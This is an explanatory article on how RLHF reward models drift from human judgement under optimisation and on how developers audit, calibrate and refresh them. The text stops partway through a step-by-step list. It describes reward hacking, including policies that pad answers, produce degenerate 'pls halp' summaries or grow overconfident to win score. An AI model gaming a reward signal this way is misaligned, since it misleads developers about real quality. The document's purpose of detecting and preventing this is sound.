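# Keeping reward models calibrated to human judgement: fresh comparisons, checkable tasks and other defences against over-optimisation

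## How a reward model stands in for people, and how training against it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people judge to be good. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, as with summaries or advice. People read pairs of answers and pick the better one in each. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any answer a numerical score. The language model then learns to give answers that score higher.

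A reward model stands in for people because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. For one early system, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 human comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning on a million summaries scored by the reward model. This substitution can work well. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was a hundred times larger.

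A reward model's score only approximates human judgement, and in a long enough training run the score will keep rising while people like the answers less and less. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, where a model learns from data too narrow for its later use. Over-optimisation comes from relying too heavily on an outside signal. Reward hacking is a particular behaviour that earns reward without doing what the developers wanted the reward to measure, such as padding an answer because long answers tend to score well.

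### From comparisons to scores

The summarisation project is a convenient example because it is documented in unusual detail. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3-style language model to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users write of their own posts. They then sampled summaries from several sources, including the current policy (the language model being trained to produce answers), its starting version and the users' own summaries. Paid contractors read a post with two summaries and chose the better one.

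To turn such choices into scores, the reward model needs a rule that connects a score to a choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two points 88%, and a lead of five points more than 99%.

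The reward model is a copy of the language model with one extra output layer that produces a single number. During training, it scores both answers in a comparison, and the formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer the person chose. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, if both answers score the same, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

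The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change any prediction. A score of 3 therefore means nothing until somebody fixes the zero. Stiennon and colleagues fixed it so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged zero. The formula also gives the probability that people will choose each answer. Researchers can compare these probabilities with how often people actually choose each answer, and the reward model's calibration is how closely the two match.

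People disagree with one another, which roughly limits how often a reward model can agree with any single person. In the summarisation data, the contractors agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. On one subset they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed among themselves (73%). Taking the majority of three contractors raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the project mostly collected one judgement per pair because it preferred more pairs to cleaner judgements. Its larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, matched an individual contractor's choice about 71% of the time on summaries from the small fine-tuned model, about as often as another contractor would.

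### Training against the score

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. Stiennon and colleagues also reduced the score to penalise the policy for drifting away from the starting model.

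Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise for the reward model's score, and it involves no training. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

To compare degrees of pushing, researchers measure how far the policy's answers have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model at the start of reinforcement learning. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

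KL = the average, over answers y drawn from the policy, of ln [ P_policy(y) / P_reference(y) ].

The KL, measured in nats, is estimated by drawing many answers from the policy, working out how many times more probable the policy makes each one than the reference model does, and averaging the natural logarithms of those ratios. Two identical models have a KL of zero. At 1 nat the policy makes its own typical answer about 2.7 times more probable than the reference model does, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times. For best-of-n sampling, the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n gives the KL without any measurement. Choosing the best of 8 answers gives a KL of 1.2 nats, the best of 64 gives 3.2, and the best of 60,000 gives 10. After reinforcement learning, the two main policies of the summarisation project were 14 and 18 nats from where they started.

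Training increases a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for a trusted standard called the gold reward, ideally people's considered judgement. On checkable tasks, such as maths problems with known results or code that comes with tests, developers can do without a learned proxy because a program called a verifier can mark the answer. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) still count the verifier as a proxy, because it marks only the final answer and not how the model reached it.

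### Why the gap opens

Part of the trouble is plain selection. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus some random error that has nothing to do with quality. Whoever picks the top scorer from a large pile of answers has picked partly for quality and partly for a lucky error, so the winner will on average be worse than its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the disappointment for the case where both quantities follow a normal distribution:

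expected gold above average = (proxy above average) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

If the error has half the variance of the gold reward, an answer that scores three points above average is expected to be two points better, or two-thirds of what its score suggests. The shortfall grows in proportion to how far above average the selected answer scores.

This explanation is incomplete, though, because under the formula the gold reward always rises with the proxy, only more slowly, while in the experiments it rises and then falls. Either the errors have a less well-behaved distribution than the formula assumes, or there is another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the policy producing outputs unlike the ones people compared.

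A reward model learns from people's comparisons of a particular set of answers. If the longer answers in that set were usually better, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which is accurate for that set. Training against it then leads the policy to write answers longer than any that people compared, and the reward model keeps rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better. Wang and colleagues describe this more generally as optimisation pushing the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

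The summarisation reward models had several such weaknesses. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it in about 76% of cases. It scored a post's title above the same title written out twice only 58% of the time. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary usually raised its score from a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, even on a forum for embarrassing stories where posters weren't asking for advice. These errors matter little while the policy seldom writes such things, but reinforcement learning makes it write whatever scores well more often.

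The reward model also agreed with people less often on summaries from the policy that had trained against it. The 6.7-billion-parameter model matched contractors' choices 62% of the time on these summaries, compared with about 70% on summaries from the fine-tuned models. But the contractors' agreement with each other also dropped on these summaries, to about 60%, so some of the decline must come from the pairs being harder to tell apart.

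### The fall as human raters saw it

To find the turning point, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. They weakened the penalty for drift from one policy to the next, so that each optimised the score harder than the last. Contractors then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit users had written.

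Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the share that people preferred fell behind what the reward model predicted, then dropped outright, and with the heaviest optimisation the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plainer account of the same work, reports that the best summaries had roughly the predicted reward of the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. The reward model was a good guide up to about the top of the range that people reached in its training data, which is what one would expect if the main cause of failure is distance from the compared answers.

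The most heavily optimised policy, at about 250 nats, summarised a post from a user asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continued with a swear-laden plea for help. The policy's other summaries were nearly identical in form, with the same misspellings, a run of question marks in the middle and "pls" or "pls halp" at or near the end, whether the subject was a landlord, a roommate or a lost job. They still conveyed the rough gist of each post. The pleas may be connected to the points available for "What should I do?", though nobody tested that link.

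This is the most desirable kind of evidence because people did the judging, but there isn't much of it. The curve covers one reward model on one task at a handful of optimisation strengths, and each further point means paying for more comparisons. People still preferred the summaries from the project's main 6.7-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length, so the curve doesn't mean that the method failed.

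### Measuring the curve with a model in people's place

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a reward model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, which Ouyang and colleagues describe, and treated its scores as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and PPO, and recorded the gold score at every stage. Most runs used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty.

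The gold score rose and then fell, as it had with human raters, and now there were enough points to fit a curve. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

where ln is the natural logarithm and α and β are constants to fit for each set-up. Zero is the average gold score of the policy before any optimisation. Roughly, α is the rate at which early optimisation pays, and β governs how soon the losses catch up.

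With the constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, invented for illustration, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 nats. It returns to zero at d = α/β = 5, or 25 nats, where the optimisation has produced no net gain.

| d | KL (nats) | Answers to sample per prompt (n) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
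| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

The third column shows why best-of-n sampling carries a fairly low risk of over-optimisation in practice, since drawing 200 billion answers to one prompt is impractical. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because each step starts from where the previous one ended. Without a penalty, the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

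The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again invented, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, or 20 nats, and the gold reward falls back to zero near 148 nats. The rise and fall are both more gradual than with best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues observed the same pattern, with reinforcement learning using far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement and for the same damage. A KL of 10 nats therefore means different things under the two methods, and a safe limit for one should not be applied to the other. Plotted against the proxy score instead of the KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had already found, with human judges, that policies from the two methods were of similar quality at the same average reward.

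The rise and fall are much better supported than the exact formulas. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve wrongly has an infinite slope at the start, but they kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that this curve also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Its gold standard was the share of comparisons that GPT-4, acting as judge, awarded to the policy. The paper also reports that a simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so the logarithm is a poor basis for a theory.

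Larger reward models were more resistant to over-optimisation. With the policy and the data fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Under reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit of a larger reward model was a later and higher peak. Making the policy larger did surprisingly little harm. A 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain from the reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. That comparison rests on only two policy sizes.

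More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. New comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Averaged across model sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule connecting the amount of data to α and β.

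Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach grew in line with √(ln M), which increases by a factor of only 1.4 over that 500-fold range. They also prove that, in a simplified setting where the gold rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, the gain can't exceed a ceiling proportional to the square root of the smaller of the KL and, roughly, ln M. Once the KL passes ln M, increasing it further doesn't raise the ceiling. If that holds outside the simplified setting, a developer should let the policy move further only in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

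The evidence for slow growth is convincing, but the evidence for the precise formula is weaker. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to separate them, although the larger proxies favoured the square root. The experiment also added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts. Part of the apparent benefit of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

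### What a simulated gold standard can tell us about people

Simulation is good for questions about the shape of a curve or the direction of an effect, such as whether the gold reward eventually falls, whether a larger reward model delays the fall, and whether one method does worse than another at the same proxy score. Answering these with people would take an enormous number of comparisons, because the differences are small and each curve needs many points. The one human curve also rises and then falls, which is some evidence that the simulations reflect what happens with human judgement.

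The constants may not carry over to human judgement, because a gold model is itself a reward model with its own weaknesses, and optimisation can push the policy towards answers unlike those the gold model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model gave it 0.48. At n = 100 the top answer was a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, a clear case of over-optimisation. At n = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, which any person would mark wrong, yet the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it had given the sponge. One riddle proves little about averages, but it shows that a gold-score curve can stay high where a human one would fall.

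The proxies and the gold model also came from the same GPT-3 family. Models with a common origin may well share mistakes, and a shared mistake doesn't appear in the gap between their scores. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not transfer.

Their gold model's labels were always consistent, whereas the summarisation contractors disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of pairs. Aouad and colleagues added noise by drawing labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which flipped about a third of them. Growth with M was still slow, though the fit was slightly looser. Random flips are the easy case, however, because they average out over enough comparisons. Aouad and colleagues leave the test with human preferences to future work.

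Human errors are often systematic, and a simulation that defines its labels as the truth cannot represent them. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), an earlier attempt at summarisation, the researchers had asked raters only to ensure accuracy. The raters came to favour sentences copied whole from the source text, and the models learned to copy. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted those raters' judgements would have taught the models to do this.

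## Checking whether the reward model still agrees with people

A developer can check whether a reward model still tracks human judgement by having people judge the policy's current answers. Training curves can't show this, because the proxy reward rises whether or not the answers are improving. The audit is simple to run but takes more care to interpret, because agreement between people and the reward model can fall for harmless reasons.

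### Running an audit

1. Draw several hundred prompts from the training set, along with some that resemble real use.
2. Have the current policy write two answers to each prompt, with the same sampling settings as in training.
3. Show each pair to a rater in random order and without the scores. Have a second person judge a share of the pairs independently.
4. Score both answers with the reward model. Record the difference between the scores and whether the rater chose the higher-scoring answer.

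The agreement rate is the share of pairs in which the rater chose the higher-scoring answer. Plotting this rate against the difference in scores gives a calibration curve.

The choice of raters affects the results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the paper behind OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who supplied its training labels. Good results then show that the model has learned to please those people, who may have missed something important. Using new raters lowers agreement slightly for reasons unrelated to drift. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. A developer who changes the rater pool between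 audits could mistake this difference for a decline.

Comparing two answers from the current policy can't reveal a fault that all its answers share. For instance, raters comparing two summaries from the over-optimised summarisation policy couldn't have voted against the closing pleas, because nearly every summary had one. A second set of pairs, each matching an answer from the current policy with one from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), can reveal such faults. It also tests directly whether training is still improving the answers.

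### Reading the calibration curve

If people choose the higher-scoring answer in only 58% of pairs whose scores differ by one point, instead of the predicted 73%, the reward model is overconfident. A 58% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, so the model's one-point difference is about three times as large as people's choices support.

An invented audit of 400 comparisons might look like this:

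| Score difference | Comparisons | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer | Observed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 120 | 56% | 54% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 140 | 73% | 58% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 90 | 88% | 70% |
| Over 2.5 | 50 | 95% | 78% |

The predictions imply that raters would agree with the reward model 74% of the time overall, but they agreed 62% of the time. People still choose the higher-scoring answer more often as the score difference grows, so the ranking contains real information, though the reward model overstates how much. Multiplying every score difference by about 0.4 would bring all four predictions within two or three percentage points of the observed figures.

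The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives the standard recipe: group the predictions into bins, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of comparisons:

ECE = Σ (comparisons in bin / all comparisons) × |observed − predicted|.

The calibration error here is 0.12, or 12 percentage points. Small samples inflate this number because chance pushes every bin away from its prediction and the formula counts each gap as positive. A few wide bins are better than many narrow ones because they reduce this inflation. A perfectly calibrated reward model would typically show an error of three or four points with four bins of 100 comparisons, and five or six with ten bins of 40.

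A reward model can have a low calibration error without being useful. A model that gave every answer the same score would predict 50% for every pair, which would be right on average if the answers were in random order. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate, but a model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other, so an audit should report both calibration and accuracy.

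A reward model's overconfidence is easy to correct after training. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a two-parameter curve that converts score differences to probabilities, using half of a benchmark's pairs, and tested it on the other half, where the average error was under three percentage points. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n sampling picks the same answers. But it affects reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where multiplying the scores by 0.4 has the same effect as making the penalty 2.5 times larger.

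*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the reward model's scores drift as the policy changes, so a calibration curve fitted at an earlier checkpoint becomes inaccurate. The same score can also mean different things for a coding question and a piece of creative writing, so a curve that looks good overall may hide overconfidence on one kind of prompt and underconfidence on another.

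### How much agreement to expect

Disagreement between raters roughly limits how often a reward model can agree with them. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, about as often as those in the summarisation project.

A reward model can sometimes exceed that figure, because it can learn the majority view, which an individual rater doesn't always hold. Suppose that in every pair, 84% of raters would choose the same answer. Two raters picked at random would agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, while a reward model that always chose the majority's answer would match a single rater 84% of the time. Suppose instead that 46% of pairs have an answer that every rater prefers, and raters choose at random on the rest. Two raters would again agree 73% of the time, but no reward model could match a single rater more often than that.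 So when raters agree 73% of the time, the best possible reward model would match a single rater between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

Collecting more judgements per pair narrows the range and shows whether the reward model gives similar scores to two answers when people are divided between them. If five raters split three to two, for example, the scores should be close. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that disagreement often comes from people wanting different things rather than from carelessness, and that standard reward models still score one answer well above the other in such cases.

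The ceiling for the reward model, which is how often people agree with each other, also changes during training. Contractors in the summarisation project agreed with each other less often on summaries from the trained policy, so each audit needs its own set of pairs rated by two people.

### How many comparisons an audit needs

Suppose agreement stood at 72% when the reward model was new, and the developer wants to notice a fall to 65%. The usual standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. The number of comparisons is

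n = [1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)]² / (0.72 − 0.65)² ≈ 335.

With 335 comparisons, observed agreement of about 67% or lower counts as a fall. Smaller falls take many more comparisons to detect, about 1,800 for a fall of three points compared with about 165 for a fall of ten points.

The calculation treats the 72% as known exactly. If it comes from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs about 690 comparisons, so it helps to measure the starting point with a large sample. The formula also treats the comparisons as independent. Ranking nine answers to one prompt yields 36 pairs, but those pairs share answers and so provide much less information than 36 pairs from different prompts. Using one pair per prompt is safer. A developer who audits often should also expect false alarms, since about one in forty audits of an unchanged reward model will wrongly indicate a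 fall.

When people compare responses from the current policy and an earlier checkpoint, the baseline is a 50% win rate. Detecting a 60% preference for either one takes about 195 comparisons, and detecting a 55% preference takes about 780.

### What happens at high scores

The most detailed published audit is in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply in conversations where they asked for help, and the more harmful one in conversations where they tried to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and held back 35% of the data for the calibration study.

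On those held-out comparisons, reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on both kinds of conversation were slightly underconfident. The comparisons reflect human choices, but the replies came from the same models as those in the training data, so the results describe the reward models before any policy was trained against them.

Bai and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy dropped when they kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and it kept dropping as they raised the threshold. They suggest that good replies are harder to tell apart and that the training data contained few of them. They also note that two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated reward model, so falling accuracy alone doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong.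 For example, their final reward model was 74% accurate on replies from the earliest models, 70% on replies selected by best-of-n sampling and 67% on replies from policies trained with reinforcement learning. A better check is to compare observed agreement with the agreement expected from the score differences.

In a stronger test, crowdworkers chatted with two checkpoints of a policy at once and chose between their replies. People preferred the later checkpoints, but by less than the reward model predicted. Much of the gap came from the prompts. The predictions were based on single replies that the policy had added to conversations written with other models, whereas in the human test the competing checkpoints wrote every reply. When the reward model scored the conversations from the human test, its predictions came much closer to the human results. An audit on stored prompts can therefore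 overestimate how well a policy behaves in long conversations.

Some of the remaining gap may come from adding up score differences. If checkpoint C beats B by two points and B beats A by two points, the formula adds these to get a four-point lead for C over A and predicts that C will win 98% of the time. Human preferences needn't add up like that, even when both of the smaller predictions are right. Developers who want to know how much a policy has improved since the start of training should compare it directly with the starting model.

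Bai and colleagues also tried a check that needs no new human judgements. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and used the second only to score the policy's replies, much as a test set is used to detect overfitting. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so they first subtracted each model's average score on a common set of replies.

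The two reward models gave very similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policy higher than the second did, so part of the apparent improvement came from quirks of the first model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

The method can't detect errors common to both halves, and there are likely to be many, since the same crowdworkers judged replies from the same language models. Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive for this reason. Agreement between the two scores is therefore only mildly reassuring, though a gap is a good reason to worry. The method also means training each reward model on half the data, although a developer can train the main one on everything and keep a smaller independent set for the second.

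### Why a benchmark score doesn't settle the matter

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers marked as better or worse. Neither the reward model nor the benchmark changes while the policy trains, so the accuracy score stays the same and can't reveal drift.

Evidence is mixed on whether a benchmark can predict which reward model will work best. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers ran 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each for best-of-16 sampling on standard tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.87.

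The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest scorers produced much worse policies because they came from a different family of language models than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those in the PPO run. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, rather than download the top-scoring reward model.

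Other studies differ on how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of training with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.77 between its benchmark and human preferences for the trained policies, and plain accuracy was among the best predictors. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports only a weak positive link between accuracy and policy performance in a synthetic setting, where reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes training four language models against 13 reward models each, with another reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement much less well than accuracy on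 the prompts used in training.

Of these results about trained policies, the one based on human preferences is the most favourable to benchmarks, so they shouldn't be dismissed. Benchmarks seem good at weeding out bad reward models but much worse at ranking the decent ones.

Benchmarks contain answers from many language models, but in training the reward model scores only the current policy's answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on benchmark answers can be a misleading guide to accuracy on the policy's own. Shang and colleagues add that some mistakes hardly matter. If the policy almost never writes a certain answer, a wrong score for it has little effect. If a bad answer wrongly outscores a better one but both score below the policy's average, training usually still makes the bad answer less likely. Their modified accuracy measure therefore doesn't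 count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but still not well.

A benchmark can also miss a reward model's systematic bias toward one chatbot's style. *CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates implied by reward model scores with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots, and found reward models that overvalued particular chatbots' answers. Repeating this check costs a developer little because the human votes already exist.

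### Removing one bias and strengthening another

An audit may find a specific fault in the reward model, such as a bias towards long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting this fault can leave the policy exploiting a different one, and that the usual tests won't reveal the change.

Suppose a reward model gives undeserved credit for length and for sounding confident. A developer measures the effect of length on a fixed set of answers and subtracts it from the score, which therefore no longer depends on length within that set. Training the policy on the corrected score doesn't reward length but still rewards sounding confident, so the policy shifts towards answers that sound more confident than any in the fixed set. The developer sees shorter answers, and the test on the fixed set shows no problem.

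Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can rule this out. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different reference models. In the first case, the correction succeeds. In the second, it improves the answers but strengthens a second bias. In the third, it strengthens a second bias without improving the answers, and in the fourth it goes too far and makes the answers worse. Every measurement on the fixed set is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof shows that such cases exist in a simple mathematical model, but not how common they are in practice.

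Their experiment is one real example. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a popular 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward, with four runs at each of three penalty strengths.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

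The policy's stated confidence also became less reliable as an indicator of whether its answers were right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, and flattery didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

It is less certain that this is substitution in the full sense. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. A policy trained to be brief may also drop the reasoning that helped it reach the right answer, which would make the result closer to overcorrection. Either way, a developer who checked only length would have counted the result as a success.

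They also re-tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all answers pooled, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of those four the new bias was stronger than the old one. The second measurement is more relevant because training compares answers to the same prompt.

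Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in learning from preferences. In five, the quality of the trained policy fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the reviewers' own re-tests. Another 12 reported that the policy improved but didn't check enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policy improved. None reported everything needed to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. Many of the corrections may still work, but the published tests aren't enough to establish that.

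The proposed remedy is to train a policy, or at least run best-of-n sampling, with and without the correction. The developer then compares the quality of the answers and tracks length, confidence and flattery together, ideally with two starting models from different families. This covers only the listed features. For open-ended tasks, people have to judge quality again, so any change to a reward model calls for a new audit.

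### Cheaper warning signs

Some signals require no human labour, so a developer can record them at every checkpoint and pay for an audit when one changes.

Answer length is the easiest feature to track. If length and reward rise together, the developer can compare scores among answers of similar length to see how much of the gain remains. Steady length is only weak evidence against over-optimisation, as the length-penalty experiment showed, so it helps to track stated confidence, agreement with the user's opinions and recurring phrases as well.

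A second scorer that isn't used in training can also help detect over-optimisation. Meta's developers used a more general reward model, trained on public data, to check *Llama 2* (2023) and saw no divergence. They also had three people rate answers on a seven-point scale and found that their main reward models tracked those ratings well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a case in which the scores diverged. Between training steps 320 and 460, one policy's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge, which was another model rather than a person, fell from 803 to 502. The two scales aren't comparable, but movement in opposite directions is a clear warning sign.

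Checkable tasks test the reward model against something that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The developer includes problems with known answers, has the reward model score the policy's attempts, and records whether each attempt is correct without using that record in training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this with a judge model that estimated the probability that a maths answer was right. Its average calibration error on the policy's own answers was 7 points, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same language model. When they trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. An overall average would have hidden this gap, so hard problems are worth checking separately. The tasks should also include open-ended questions, since the multiple-choice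 test in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment missed a 15-point fall in trivia accuracy.

### When to stop, roll back or refresh

A warning sign alone justifies only an audit and perhaps a pause, because it may have a harmless explanation. Longer answers may be better, and a second reward model that disagrees with the first may itself be wrong. The next step depends on the results of the human evaluation.

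| Audit result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement has fallen, but only as far as the score differences predict | The policy's answers have become closer in quality | Continue, and expect smaller gains |
| People still favour higher-scoring answers, but less than predicted | The reward model is overconfident | Limit further movement and schedule a refresh round |
| People agree with each other, but their choices no longer follow the scores | The reward model can't rank the policy's current answers | Stop and run a refresh round |
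| People prefer answers from an earlier checkpoint | Over-optimisation | Stop, roll back to the checkpoint people liked best, and run a refresh round before resuming |

The last result outweighs the others because a reward model can rank the current policy's answers quite well even as those answers get worse overall. Good calibration is no reason to keep a policy that people like less than its predecessor. Rolling back without a refresh round achieves little, since training against the same reward model would probably produce a similar policy again.

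The audit's comparisons can go into the refreshed reward model's training data, but a developer who does that needs new ones to test it.

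## Collecting new human comparisons from the current model

In a refresh round, people compare answers from the current policy, and the developer retrains the reward model on their choices. This addresses the main cause of over-optimisation, because people judge the new kinds of answers that the policy has learned to write during training.

New comparisons can correct a reward model's bias towards long answers. Suppose people usually preferred the longer answer when the choices ran from 50 to 200 words, and training has since led the policy to write 400. In the next round, people compare answers of 350 and 450 words and mostly choose the shorter. A reward model trained on both sets of comparisons can learn that extra length improves an answer up to a point and then makes it worse.

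The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated rounds of this kind "iterated RLHF" or "online RLHF" and describes them as effective but expensive and slow.

### One round, step by step

1. Freeze a checkpoint of the policy. Use the one that people liked best in the last audit, which may not be the most recent.
2. Sample two answers to each of a new set of prompts. Most should come from the frozen policy. Pair some of these with answers from an earlier checkpoint, as in an audit.
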